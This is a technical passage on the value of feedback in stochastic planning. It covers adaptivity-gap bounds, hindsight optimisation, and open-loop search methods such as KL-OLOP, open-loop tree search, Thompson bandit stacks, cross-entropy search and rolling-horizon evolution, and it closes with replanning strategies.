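In some problems, mathematicians can bound the benefit of feedback without solving any particular instance. They usually measure this benefit as a ratio. *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) defines the adaptivity gap as the expected value of the best adaptive (closed-loop) policy divided by that of the best non-adaptive (open-loop) policy, in the worst case over all instances of a problem. A gap of 4 means that, on every instance, the best open-loop plan earns at least a quarter of the closed-loop optimum in expectation.

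In the stochastic knapsack problem, each item has a known value and a random size, which the packer learns only by putting the item in. Packing ends when an item overflows the knapsack, and that item earns nothing. Dean and colleagues give an example with a knapsack of capacity 1 and three items worth 1 each:

- Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability.
- Item 2 has size 0.8.
- Item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability.

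The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3. Item 1 always fits, and item 2 then fits half the time, so the expected value is 1.5. An adaptive packer also starts with item 1, then tries item 2 if item 1 was small. Otherwise it tries item 3, which fits half the time in that case. This raises the expected value to 1.75, about 1.17 times that of the fixed order.

Dean and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 4. If the knapsack has capacity 1 and any larger item is counted as size 1, the items a policy tries have a total size of at most 2, because everything before the last item fits and the last item adds at most 1. The policy must choose each item before learning its size, so it can't select the ones that happen to be small. The expected sizes of the items it tries therefore also add up to at most 2 on average, for any policy. A fixed order can come within a constant factor of the most value this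 limit allows by starting with the items that offer the most value for their expected size, or by packing a single item if one is valuable enough.

The exact gap is still unknown, but Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raise the lower bound from 1.25 to 1.37, which places the gap between 1.37 and 4. They also study a riskier version in which an overflow forfeits everything already packed, as when a drone runs out of battery and loses its samples. The gap in this version is between 2 and 8.47. Feedback can matter more here because it helps the packer decide when to stop. Checking the remaining space just once can improve on the best fixed plan by a factor of up to 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. In the worst case for the fixed plan, the first item leaves an unpredictable amount of room, and each of many other items exactly fits a different amount.

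A similar limit applies to submodular objectives, which have diminishing returns. Each new item adds less when the agent already has more, as a second sensor in a room adds less than the first. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, prove that the adaptivity gap is exactly e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, if the items' results are independent, an extra item never hurts, and the agent's choices are limited in a standard way, such as by a maximum number of items. The best fixed selection then achieves at least 63% of the closed-loop optimum.

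The worst-case example has m targets and m² attempts, each of which succeeds with probability 1/m. The best fixed plan makes m attempts at each target. An adaptive agent keeps trying one target until it succeeds, then moves on to the next. With ten targets and 100 attempts, the fixed plan covers 6.5 targets on average and the adaptive agent covers 8.8. With 100 targets and 10,000 attempts, they cover about 63 and 96. The fixed plan wastes attempts on targets it has already covered, but diminishing returns limit the loss.

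The proof starts from the best adaptive policy and records how often it chooses each item. A plan that picks items at random with the same frequencies, without looking at results, achieves at least 63% of that policy's expected value, and some fixed selection does at least as well as the random plan. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh also analyse a closed-loop rule that always picks the item with the highest expected gain, given the results so far. When the only limit is the number of items, this rule has the same 63% guarantee.

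These bounds depend on their assumptions:

- If results are not independent, one observation can reveal where the reward is. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh describe n boxes, one of which contains a prize, and an extra item that reveals which one. An agent that may choose two items can look first and always win the prize. A fixed choice wins it with probability at most 2/n, so the ratio is at least n/2.
- If extra attempts have a cost, an adaptive agent can stop after the first success, but a fixed plan cannot. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that this can also make the ratio arbitrarily large.
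- If early choices restrict later ones, independence is not enough. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) constructs a tree with L layers in which the agent can collect value only along a single path from the root. An agent that checks the branches at each fork and follows one that turns out to be active earns an amount proportional to L. Every non-adaptive policy earns at most an amount proportional to 1/L, so the ratio grows with L².

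Many planning problems are more like these exceptions than like the knapsack, because the best next action often depends on the state the previous action produced. If an action leads to one of n equally likely states, and each state requires a different next action to win the prize, feedback multiplies the expected return by n. A planner should therefore rely on a constant-factor guarantee only after checking that the problem meets its conditions.

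### Estimating the value by simulation

For other problems, simulation can give a lower and an upper bound on V_closed. Let ω stand for one complete future, meaning the result of every random event that could affect the agent. Let G(A, ω) be the return from action sequence A in that future. Then

max over A of E[G(A, ω)] ≤ V_closed ≤ E[max over A of G(A, ω)]

The left side is V_open. The right side is the value when the agent can see the whole future before choosing its actions. It is at least V_closed, because in any one future the best policy takes some sequence of actions, and that sequence can't beat the best one for that future.

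Hindsight optimisation finds the best plan for each sampled future and averages the results. In *Planning Under Temporal Uncertainty Using Hindsight Optimization*, Kiesel and Ruml describe this as swapping the order of the average and the maximum. The swap makes planning easier because each sampled future is a deterministic problem.

A practical estimate takes four steps:

1. Search for a good action sequence.
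2. Draw a fresh set of futures, run the sequence in each of them, and average the returns. Call the result L.
3. Find the best sequence separately for each of those futures, and average their returns. Call the result H.
4. Calculate H − L. Apart from sampling error, the value of feedback is no larger than this.

The last step works even if the search missed the best sequence, because a worse sequence only lowers L and makes the estimate more conservative. With 4 actions and 5 time steps, step 3 checks at most 1,024 sequences in each future. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the standard errors of L and H are at most about 0.022 with 500 futures.

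The futures in step 2 have to be new because the search tends to select sequences that were lucky in its own simulations. Suppose 1,024 sequences each succeed half the time, and the planner tests each one 100 times. The sequence with the best results will typically have succeeded in about 66 of its 100 tests. Testing it again in new simulations would give an estimate of around 50%.

In step 3, the same action under the same conditions must produce the same result every time the planner tries it within one sampled future. Kiesel and Ruml's planner, written for an office robot, records each random outcome in a table the first time it comes up. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, attach a random seed to each sampled state instead. The planner must also find the best sequence for each future, because otherwise H may be too low to serve as an upper bound.

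The upper bound can be much too high. Suppose a prize worth 100 is behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and the agent must open one without any clue. Every policy earns 50 on average, so L is about 50. But in each sampled future the prize's location is fixed, and the best sequence opens the right door, so H is 100. By this calculation, feedback could be worth up to 50, but it is worth nothing because the agent learns where the prize is only after choosing.

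The table below compares the bounds in this and earlier examples. The last row uses an instance from Dean and colleagues in which each item is worth 1 and is equally likely to take up no space or overflow the knapsack.

| Problem | Best open-loop plan | Best closed-loop policy | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine states (return) | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Two doors (return) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Noise with a = 1, ten steps (cost) | 55 | 10 | 0 |
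| Knapsack with 20 such items (value) | about 1 | about 1 | 10 |

Hindsight gives the right answer in the nine-state problem because the agent sees the random outcome before needing to use it. In the noise problem, a planner with hindsight cancels each push before it arrives, so the cost is zero. In the knapsack problem, such a planner picks the items that turn out to take up no space, which no real packer could identify in advance.

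Planners also use hindsight optimisation to choose actions. For each first action, the planner averages the best results that could follow it in the sampled futures. It takes the action with the highest average, observes the result and repeats. McKenney and Ruml tested this method in a simulated naval game, where a ship protects cargo vessels from hidden submarines. Over 200 random worlds, the method had a lower average cost than fixed patrols and a patrol that reacted to attacks. A version that never updated its beliefs about the submarines did worse than the full method but still beat the patrols. The only agent that beat the full method used the same planner but could see the submarines.

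But an inflated estimate can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose the agent can either take a guaranteed 60 or enter a room containing the two doors. Hindsight optimisation values the room at 100, so the agent enters and earns 50 on average. If someone at the entrance offers to reveal the right door for 10, the agent declines because the method values that option at only 90, even though the hint would raise its average from 50 to 90. The error comes from assuming that the agent will know the future when it makes its later choices. If the guaranteed 60 and the two doors are all available as first actions, the method evaluates each door across all the sampled futures and correctly values it at 50, so the agent takes the 60.

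If H − L is less than the gain that would justify a closed-loop planner, there is no need to build one. A larger difference may come from useful feedback or from knowledge that no agent could have, and simulating a simple feedback rule can help tell them apart. In the noise problem with a = 1, the bounds on cost are 0 and 55, but the rule u = −x costs 10, so at least 45 of the difference comes from feedback. If no simple rule does better than the fixed sequence, the source of the difference remains unclear, and a planner may need to compute tighter bounds inside a search tree.

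## Building an open-loop search

If a problem is large because of its random outcomes, and feedback would add little, a planner can search over action sequences instead of policies. There may still be far too many sequences to try. With 4 actions and 28 steps, there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ sequences, and 10,000 simulator calls are enough to simulate only 357 of them. A useful search therefore has to get information about many sequences from each one it simulates, and the designs below differ mainly in how they do that.

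### Sharing results between sequences

The slides for Bubeck and Munos's *Open-Loop Optimistic Planning* start with uniform planning, which simulates every action sequence of a fixed length once. With four actions and 10,000 calls, the planner can search five steps ahead, which takes 5 × 4⁵ = 5,120 calls, but not six, which would take 6 × 4⁶ = 24,576.

A single trial gives a poor estimate of a noisy reward. But each first action is shared by 256 of the 1,024 sequences, so the planner can average 256 samples of its reward. It has 64 samples for each opening pair of actions, 16 for each opening three, and so on. It estimates the value of a whole sequence by adding up the discounted average rewards at each step. A planner that treated the 1,024 sequences as separate options would have only one sample for each.

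### Open-Loop Optimistic Planning

Uniform planning simulates bad openings as often as good ones. *Open Loop Optimistic Planning* (Bubeck and Munos, 2010) keeps the shared averages but concentrates the simulations on promising sequences. Its planner, OLOP, calculates an optimistic estimate for each sequence and simulates the sequence with the highest estimate. If that estimate was too high, the new samples lower it and OLOP switches to another sequence. According to *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards* (2026), OLOP has an advantage over a naive use of general optimisation methods because it reuses information across sequences.

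Leurent and Maillard (2019), in *Practical Open-Loop Optimistic Planning*, set out the method for rewards between 0 and 1:

1. Split the budget of n simulator calls into M trajectories of L steps. L is ln M / (2 ln(1/γ)), rounded up, and M is the largest number for which M × L is at most n.
2. For every opening tried so far, store the number of trials T and the average reward at its last step.
3. Calculate an upper bound U on the value of each opening, using the formula below.
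4. Give each full sequence the lowest bound among its own openings. This is its B-value.
5. Simulate the sequence with the highest B-value, and update the statistics of all its openings.
6. After M trajectories, carry out the first action that the planner has tried most often.

For an opening of h actions, the bound is

U = Σ γᵗ × (average reward at step t + √(2 ln M / Tₜ)) + γʰ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to h and Tₜ is the number of trials of the first t actions. The square root is an exploration bonus like the one in UCB1. The last term assumes that every reward after step h will be 1, the highest possible.

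With a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 calls, the split gives 357 trajectories of 28 steps. At that length, γᴸ is about 1/√M, so omitting rewards beyond the horizon matters about as much as the sampling error in the planner's averages. Uniform planning with the same budget reaches a depth of only five steps.

A direct implementation would store a bound for every opening in the full tree, about 10¹⁷ of them in this example. Leurent and Maillard use a "lazy" version that stores only the openings already tried and their immediate extensions. Each trajectory adds at most A × L nodes, so the tree has at most about 40,000 nodes here. They prove that the lazy version makes the same choices as the direct one, apart from how it breaks ties. It recalculates the bounds after every trajectory, so its running time grows with A × L × M², which is about 14 million in this example.

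### When the bounds exceed 1

OLOP has a flaw that can make it behave much like uniform planning. Its upper bound on a reward, the average plus an exploration bonus, is often above 1, even though rewards never exceed 1. Suppose the planner has tried an action 20 times, with an average reward of 0.5. With M = 357, the bonus is √(2 ln 357 / 20), or about 0.77, so the upper bound is 1.27.

Adding an action to an opening should never raise its bound, because the shorter opening's bound already assumes the best possible future. But here the longer opening replaces an assumed reward of 1 with a bound of 1.27, so its total goes up. A sequence's B-value is the lowest bound among its openings, which here is the bound for the first action alone. All 4²⁷ sequences that start with this action therefore have the same B-value, so the planner cannot rank them and, as Leurent and Maillard point out, samples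 them uniformly. Once it has explored the first steps enough to bring their bounds below 1, the same problem appears further down the tree.

The better an action is, the more trials it takes for its bound to fall below 1. An action with an average reward of 0.5 takes 48 trials, and one with an average of 0.9 takes 1,176, more than three times the number of trajectories in the whole search.

Leurent and Maillard's repair, KL-OLOP, uses a different upper bound on each reward. It takes the largest q between 0 and 1 that satisfies

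T × d(p, q) ≤ 2 ln M + 2 ln ln M

where p is the average reward and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are:

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the action with 20 trials and an average of 0.5, the new bound is 0.94. In the new formula, d grows without limit as q approaches 1, so a single reward below 1 brings the bound below 1. This separates sequences that would still tie if the old bounds were capped at 1. Longer openings can no longer have higher bounds, so step 4 is unnecessary.

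KL-OLOP keeps OLOP's theoretical guarantee, and in Leurent and Maillard's experiments it needed about a tenth as many simulations as OLOP. For practical use, they recommend replacing the right-hand side with ln M. With this change, the search explores less and no longer has the guarantee. They warn that it might settle too early on a poor sequence when outcomes are very random.

KL-OLOP suits problems with a small set of actions, rewards with known bounds and a fixed simulation budget. The planner needs to know the budget in advance because the budget determines M and L. Visit counts show whether the search is working. If they are still spread evenly across the branches late in the search, the planner cannot yet distinguish better sequences from worse ones. In a highway driving problem with 1,000 simulator calls, OLOP's tree was almost evenly balanced, while KL-OLOP's was concentrated in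 a few branches.

### How quickly the regret falls

Bubeck and Munos measure performance by simple regret, the value of the best sequence minus the value of the best sequence that starts with the recommended action. How fast it falls depends on κ (kappa), a measure of how many sequences are nearly as good as the best.

An opening of h actions is near-optimal if its best continuation comes within 2γʰ⁺¹/(1 − γ) of the best sequence in value. That margin is twice the most that rewards after step h could add. The number of near-optimal openings grows roughly like κʰ, where κ is between 1 and the number of actions. For example, if two of four actions are equally good at every step and the other two end all further reward, κ is 2. If only one action avoids that loss at each step, κ is 1.

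Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret after n simulator calls shrinks at least as fast as

- n^(−ln(1/γ) / ln κ) if κ is above 1/γ²
- n^(−1/2) otherwise

For a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is κ = 1.23. The table shows how much larger the budget must be to halve this regret bound.

| κ | Increase in budget needed to halve the regret |
|---|---|
| 1.23 or less | 4 times |
| 1.5 | about 14 times |
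| 2 | about 96 times |
| 5 | about 40,000 times |
| 5⁸ = 390,625 | about 2¹²² times |

With five actions, κ = 5 is the worst case, and OLOP's guarantee is then no better than that of uniform planning. Bubeck and Munos prove that no planner can improve on this worst-case rate by more than a logarithmic factor. The last row is the worst case for eight agents with five actions each, where every joint action is a separate option. With a discount factor of 0.8, which gives less weight to distant rewards, halving the regret at κ = 5 takes about 150 times the budget instead of 40,000 times.

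The planner doesn't need the value of κ, and a high κ does not always mean a bad result. If all sequences earn the same reward, κ is at its maximum, but any choice has zero regret. The rate matters when many sequences are nearly as good as the best one and the small differences between them are important.

This regret compares the planner with the best sequence, not the best policy. In the nine-state problem, OLOP's regret would fall to zero even though the best policy earns 10 more than the best sequence.

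### Open-loop tree search

Open-loop Monte Carlo tree search doesn't need a fixed budget or bounded rewards, so it is often easier to use. In *Open Loop Search for General Video Game Playing*, Perez Liebana, Dieskau and colleagues (2015) applied open-loop search to the problem of playing many different video games with one program.

Each simulation follows the four steps of ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, except that an action always leads to the same child node, whatever state results. Each node stores a count and an average return for every action, but no state. After each simulation, the planner updates these statistics for every action on the path, using the discounted return from that step onwards.

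The planner doesn't store the states it simulates, so it has to run the simulator again each time it passes through the tree. *Analysis of Vanilla Rolling Horizon Evolution Parameters in General Video Game Playing* (2017) and *Population Seeding Techniques for Rolling Horizon Evolution in General Video Game Playing* (2017) both use an agent of this kind. The repeated simulation takes extra time. In a deterministic problem, a planner that stored states could extend a node at depth 10 with one simulator call, while the open-loop planner must first make ten calls to reach that node.

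At the end, the planner can choose the root action with the highest average or the one with the most visits. The second rule is less likely to pick an action that did well in a few lucky trials.

A single simulation adds at most one node, so memory grows in proportion to the number of simulations.

When a node merges several states, an action can be legal in some of them and illegal in others. For example, if a robot calls a lift, it can enter the lift only if it has arrived, but it can always take the stairs. Suppose the lift has arrived in 30% of the simulations, and entering it earns 10, while the stairs earn 6. "Enter" has the higher average, but it is impossible in the other 70% of simulations. Phan and colleagues handle this by masking, which means that at each node the planner ignores the statistics of any action that is illegal in the current simulated state.

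Masking gives the search a little feedback. The estimate for calling the lift approaches 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2, which no fixed sequence can achieve but a robot that replans can, if it can see whether the lift has arrived. Otherwise, the estimate is too high. Masking also distorts UCB1, because the exploration bonus for "enter" keeps growing in simulations where the robot could not have chosen it. Counting only the simulations in which an action was legal avoids this.

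With enough simulations, the tree converges to the best open-loop plan. The choices at the deepest nodes settle first, which stabilizes the returns at the nodes above them, and so on up to the root. But convergence can take a very long time. Leurent and Maillard note that UCT, the standard tree search based on UCB1, can do much worse than uniform planning when a narrow path to a high reward lies inside a branch that otherwise looks bad. The open-loop version also uses UCB1, so it has the same weakness.

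An exploration constant that is too small can also make the search settle too early. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information* (2026) gives the constant's theoretical value as √2, which suits returns between 0 and 1. In a game with scores in the thousands, the resulting exploration bonus would have almost no effect, and the planner would keep repeating whatever did best in its first few simulations. Phan and colleagues set the constant to the range of rewards in each problem. They also saw one open-loop tree stop at fewer than 550 nodes after 4,096 simulations, which they took as a sign that the search had converged and would not improve further.

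*Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (2024) explains that an agent with little time per move cannot simulate every game to the end, so it has to stop simulations early and evaluate unfinished positions. Using the score to evaluate them is risky, because in some games a high score does not mean that the player is close to winning. In those games, a longer search finds higher scores without improving the chance of winning.

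Tree search is a good choice when there are few actions, many outcomes and enough memory, and when the best later action depends on the earlier ones. The tree can represent that dependence because it keeps separate statistics for each opening sequence of actions.

### A bandit for each time step

Some devices have too little memory for a growing search tree. An open-loop planner can instead use a stack of bandits, one for each time step. With horizon h and A actions, it stores h × A sets of statistics, however many simulations it runs.

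*Stacked Thompson Bandits* (Belzner and Gabor, 2017) describes a simple version in which each plan either succeeds or fails. The test problem is a robot on a grid with randomly placed obstacles. The robot must make ten moves with fewer than three collisions, and a failed move takes it in the opposite direction. There are 1,048,576 possible plans, but the planner stores only 80 numbers: a count of successes and a count of failures for each of the four actions at each of the ten steps.

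The planner builds a plan one step at a time using Thompson sampling. At each step, it draws a success rate for each action from a Beta distribution based on that action's counts of successes and failures, then picks the action with the highest draw. It simulates the finished plan once and adds the result, a success or a failure, to the counts of every action in the plan. An action with three successes and one failure has an estimated success rate of 4/6. An untried action is equally likely to draw any rate from 0 to 1, so it still has a one-in-three chance of drawing the higher one.

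Phan and colleagues' version, POSTS, works with numerical returns and hidden states. It updates each bandit with the return from that step onwards, so earlier rewards do not affect an action's estimated value. For each action at each step, the planner stores the number of trials, the average return and the variance. With 4 actions and 100 steps, it stores 1,200 numbers, however many simulations it runs.

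Thompson sampling also needs an initial assumption about returns. POSTS uses a normal-gamma distribution, which describes uncertainty about both the mean and the variance of a normal distribution. Its parameter β₀ controls how much the planner explores early on. Suppose an action has been tried ten times, with an average return of 20 and a variance of 25. With Phan and colleagues' other settings, the random draws for its mean have a standard deviation of about 5 if β₀ is 1,000 and about 25 if β₀ is 32,000. After 1,000 trials, both standard deviations are 0.3 or less. A high β₀ makes the planner less likely to settle on one action too early, but uses more of the budget on exploration.

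### What the stack leaves out

Saving memory this way loses information about how actions work together. Suppose an agent chooses one of four actions at each of two steps. Inserting a key and then turning it earns 10. Doing only one of these earns nothing, and any other pair of actions earns 5.

If the other step is random, inserting the key at the first step earns 10 a quarter of the time, or 2.5 on average. Each of the other first actions earns 5 three-quarters of the time, or 3.75 on average. Turning the key at the second step has the same disadvantage. Both bandits therefore start choosing their key action less often, which makes the other's key action even less useful. The stack will usually settle on a plan worth 5. A tree has separate statistics for the second step after inserting the key, so it learns that turning earns 10 there, and its estimate for inserting the key rises towards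 10.

The bandits also disturb each other while they learn. The returns of the second bandit depend on the states that the first bandit's choices lead to, and on what the third bandit does next. If all of them change at once, each is trying to learn from returns whose distribution keeps shifting. Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Thompson Sampling Stacks for Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning*, designed a planner called SYMBOL to prevent this:

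1. Start with a single bandit for the first step, and choose all later actions with a fixed rollout policy.
2. After each simulation, measure how much the chosen action's average has changed. Treat the bandit as converged when the mean of its recent changes, for example the last eight, falls below a threshold.
3. Once the first bandit has converged, add one for the second step, and continue in this way.
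4. If an earlier bandit starts to change again, stop updating all the later ones until it settles.

The stack never has more bandits than the horizon has steps, and often has far fewer. With a horizon of 100, it used between 20 and 30 bandits in one benchmark and fewer than 10 in another. Too low a threshold delays the later bandits, and too high a threshold lets them learn from returns that are still changing. In the experiments, SYMBOL kept improving at budgets where POSTS seemed to have converged too early.

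However, SYMBOL does not solve the problem with the key. Its first bandit learns which action is best when the second is random, and inserting the key still averages only 2.5. By the time the planner adds the second bandit, the first already favors another action. Updating the bandits in order stabilizes their estimates but does not restore the link between the two actions.

A long horizon makes returns noisier for both stack and tree planners. Suppose each step adds independent noise with variance 1 and there is no discounting. The return over h steps then has variance h. If two first actions differ by 1 in expected return, the planner needs about 8h trials of each for that difference to equal two standard errors, which is 80 trials for a horizon of 10 and 800 for a horizon of 100. Each trial is also ten times longer at the longer horizon, so the total work increases a hundredfold. In most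 of Phan and colleagues' tests of POSTS and the tree planners, extending the horizon beyond 100 steps brought no significant improvement or made the results worse, and they suggest this variance as an explanation. If a planner does better with a shorter horizon, noise is the likely reason. Discounting limits the noise. With γ = 0.9, the variance in this example never exceeds about 5.3.

A stack is therefore best for tight memory limits and for problems where an action's value depends more on when the agent takes it than on the exact actions before it. Belzner and Gabor saw some runs get stuck on poor plans, and suggest running several stacks independently to reduce this risk.

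### Continuous actions and cross-entropy search

Trees and bandit stacks both need a list of actions. A robot's motors can take any value within a range, and dividing each range into a few settings soon produces too many combinations. With 20 joints and three settings for each, there are about 3.5 billion actions at every step.

One alternative is to treat the whole action sequence as a single point, so a ten-step plan with one number per action is a point in ten-dimensional space. Weinstein and Littman, in *Sample-based Planning and Learning for Continuous Markov Decision Processes*, describe HOLOP, which repeatedly divides this space into smaller regions. It tracks the average return in each region, adds a bonus for regions that are large or little explored, and samples most finely where returns are high. The computation it needs does not depend on the number of states. But splitting every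 dimension in half once gives 1,024 regions for ten numbers and about 10⁶⁰ for 200, so the method cannot cover a 200-dimensional space evenly.

For problems such as making a simulated humanoid walk, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *Open-Loop Planning in Large-Scale Stochastic Domains*, used cross-entropy optimisation instead. A common version of the method works like this:

1. Choose a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the sequence.
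2. Draw a batch of sequences from these normal distributions.
3. Simulate every sequence and rank them by return.
4. Keep the best few, often the top 10%, and call them the elite.
5. Set the new means and standard deviations to those of the elite, and repeat from step 2.
6. When the budget runs out, carry out the first action of the mean sequence.

Weinstein and Littman's planner replans after each action. The planner can start the next search from the mean action sequence of the previous search, with the first action removed and a new one added at the end.

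A plan for 20 joints over ten steps has 200 numbers to choose, so the planner stores 200 means and 200 standard deviations. It also needs temporary space for the elite samples. The memory required doesn't depend on the number of states or possible outcomes.

The standard deviations can shrink too far before the search reaches a good sequence. Suppose the planner is choosing one number, and higher values are better up to 5. The search starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the batches are large and the elite is the top 10%, each round moves the mean up by about 1.75 standard deviations and reduces the standard deviation to 41% of its previous value. The steps get smaller so quickly that the mean never gets past 3. A planner can avoid this by starting with a larger standard deviation or setting a minimum for it.

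Having many numbers causes the opposite problem, because the search barely moves. Suppose all 200 numbers matter equally. With the same 10% cut-off, a round then improves each mean by only about 0.12 standard deviations. If the batch has 500 sequences, the elite has 50, and the sampling error in each mean is about 0.14 standard deviations, which is larger than the improvement. *CEM-GD Planner for Model-Based RL* (Huang, Lale and colleagues, 2021) similarly notes that long horizons and actions with many dimensions require many more samples. Its planner adds gradient descent, which uses the slope of the return to improve a sequence directly, so the planner must be able to calculate the model's slope.

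When outcomes are random, cross-entropy search optimises a quantile of the returns, not their average (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013, *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*). Suppose the search samples 50 copies of a safe sequence that always earns 20 and 50 copies of a gamble that earns either 30 or 0 with equal probability, then keeps the ten highest-scoring copies. The gamble earns only 15 on average, but about 25 of its copies will earn 30, so the top ten are all gambles.

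Averaging several simulations of each sequence before ranking them reduces this bias. Ten simulations per sequence are not enough here, because about nine of the 50 gambles will still average more than 20. With 30, only about one will, but the planner then has to run 30 times as many simulations or use smaller batches. A search that keeps choosing sequences with good best cases but poor averages probably needs more simulations per sequence.

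Like a bandit stack, separate normal distributions don't capture how the actions in a sequence depend on each other. If a vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side, the elite may contain some sequences that go left and some that go right. Their mean goes straight into the obstacle, and it remains a poor plan unless later rounds happen to favour one side. The planner can avoid this by carrying out the first action of the best sequence it has tested, instead of the first action of the mean.

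### Rolling-horizon evolution

Rolling-horizon evolution also improves a batch of sequences, but it keeps the sequences instead of summarising them as means and standard deviations. The planner starts with a population of random sequences and simulates each one. It then makes new sequences by changing some actions at random or by joining parts of two good sequences, and replaces the worst sequences with better new ones. After the last round, it carries out the first action of the best sequence. The method works with both discrete and continuous actions, and a population of 20 sequences with 28 steps each requires storing only 560 actions.

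Keeping whole sequences preserves combinations of actions. In the example with the key, a random sequence has a 1 in 16 chance of inserting the key and then turning it. A population of 20 has a 72% chance of containing at least one such sequence. Such a sequence earns 10 and all others earn at most 5, so the planner keeps it. The chance of finding a combination at random falls quickly as the combination gets longer.

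When outcomes are random, the planner should simulate the surviving sequences again in each round. Otherwise a bad sequence with one lucky result can stay at the top indefinitely. The population can also fill up with near-copies of one sequence, so that recombination produces little that is new. Counting the distinct sequences makes this easy to detect.

The population size, mutation rate and other settings can be combined in too many ways to test them all. *Rolling Horizon Evolutionary Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (Gaina, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) reports that these methods had beaten the previous best results across many games, but the best results in each game depended heavily on the configuration. The method is therefore most attractive when the planner will face similar problems often enough to justify tuning it.

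### Memory and warning signs

The table compares storage for a problem with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. KL-OLOP sets its own horizon, which is 28 steps with the smaller budget and 38 with the larger. The other methods use a horizon of 28 steps. For cross-entropy search, each action is a single continuous number.

| Method | Stored after 10,000 simulator calls | Stored after 100,000 calls |
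|---|---|---|
| KL-OLOP, lazy version | up to 40,000 nodes | up to 400,000 nodes |
| Open-loop tree search | up to 357 nodes | up to 3,571 nodes |
| Bandit stack | 112 sets of statistics | 112 sets of statistics |
| Cross-entropy search | 28 means and 28 standard deviations | 28 means and 28 standard deviations |
| Rolling-horizon evolution, population of 20 | 560 actions | 560 actions |

With any method, running the search several times from the same state with different random seeds can reveal problems. The planner should then test each recommended sequence in new simulations. If the sequences differ but their returns are nearly equal, the disagreement is harmless. If the returns differ, increasing the simulation budget helps identify the cause. More simulations bring the runs closer together if noise caused the difference, but runs that settled too early tend to keep their own choices.

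Agreement between runs is less informative, because a method can make the same mistake every time. Nearly every run of a bandit stack would miss the plan with the key, and their returns would all be close to 5. Searching just the first two or three steps with a tree can check for this and takes little compute. If the tree finds a much better opening, the value of one action probably depends on another in a way that the stack cannot represent.

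## How long to commit before looking again

Once a search has found a good action sequence, the agent has to decide how many of the actions to carry out before observing the state and planning again. Most of the planners described so far carry out only the first action, which gives the agent as much feedback as possible but requires a new search at every step.

### Replanning after every step

Control engineers call the careful form of this method open-loop feedback control. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009), a set of lecture notes, gives it three steps:

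1. Use everything observed so far to calculate the belief about the current state.
2. Find the action sequence with the best expected return from now until the end of the task, assuming no further observations.
3. Carry out its first action, observe the result, and go back to step 1.

Receding-horizon control works in the same way but looks only a fixed number of steps ahead.

On average, open-loop feedback control does at least as well as following the original plan to the end. *Performance of the a priori stochastic-optimal feedback control law* (Early and Early, 1973) proved this in general, after earlier papers had only shown examples. The lecture notes credit their version to a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas.

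The proof works backwards from the end of the task. With one action left, there is nothing further to replan, so replanning is at least as good as following the original plan. With more actions left, the agent takes the first action and then makes a new plan. The new plan is at least as good as the rest of the original, because the rest of the original is still an option and the planner picks the best sequence for what the agent now knows. If replanning from that point on is at least as good as following the new plan, it is also at least as good as following the original. The result for one action therefore extends to two, then three, and so on.

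A similar argument applies to rollout, which starts from a simple policy instead of a plan. Rollout simulates each possible action followed by the simple policy, then takes the action with the best average result. It does at least as well as the simple policy. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, relates model predictive control to programs such as the chess-playing AlphaZero through the combination of offline training and online planning.

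The guarantee holds only if the planner averages over the random outcomes. Many planners save computation by replacing each random disturbance with its mean, which is called certainty-equivalent control. An MIT course solution gives an example where this does worse than never looking. A vehicle starts at the origin, and each of two gusts pushes it either 0.5 to the right and 0.71 forward, or equally far in the opposite direction. The agent can steer only left or right, and it tries to minimize the final distance from the origin.

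The best open-loop plan is not to steer. Half the time the gusts cancel, and otherwise the vehicle ends 1.73 away, so the average distance is 0.87. A certainty-equivalent planner treats the second gust as zero, so after the first gust it steers back by 0.5, and the vehicle ends either 0.5 or 1.5 away, with an average of 1. A planner that considers both possible second gusts does not steer back, because doing so does not help on average, and its average distance stays at 0.87.

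Averaging takes more computation, but *A comparison of control strategies applied to a pricing problem in retail* (2017) found that averaging brought profits in a retail pricing problem an order of magnitude closer to the optimum than certainty-equivalent control.

The guarantee also assumes that every search finds the best sequence. A sampling-based planner may replace a good plan with a worse one that happened to do better in simulation. To reduce this risk, it can compare the new plan with the remaining actions of the old one in fresh simulations, and switch only if the new plan does better. A receding horizon weakens the guarantee too, because the planner ignores what happens beyond it. The lecture notes mention an example in Bertsekas's textbook where a longer horizon makes the results worse.

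The guarantee that replanning does at least as well as the original plan may be weak, because open-loop plans often do badly when there is noise. In the scalar noise system with a = 1, the best open-loop plan has a cost of 55 over ten steps. Replanning has a cost of 10, the lowest any policy can achieve, but the guarantee only limits its cost to at most 55.

### What replanning leaves out

Replanning corrects errors after they occur, but the planner still chooses each action without counting the benefit of keeping options open or gaining information. In the nine-state problem, it therefore computes a value of 15 for going up and takes the safe branch, which yields 20, even though going up and then replanning would yield 30.

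Raising the reward on the safe branch from 14 to 16 would almost halve the agent's total reward. With 14 on the safe branch, the planner would go up, because it values going up at 15. It would then observe the new state, replan and receive 30. With 16 on the safe branch, it would take that branch and receive 16.

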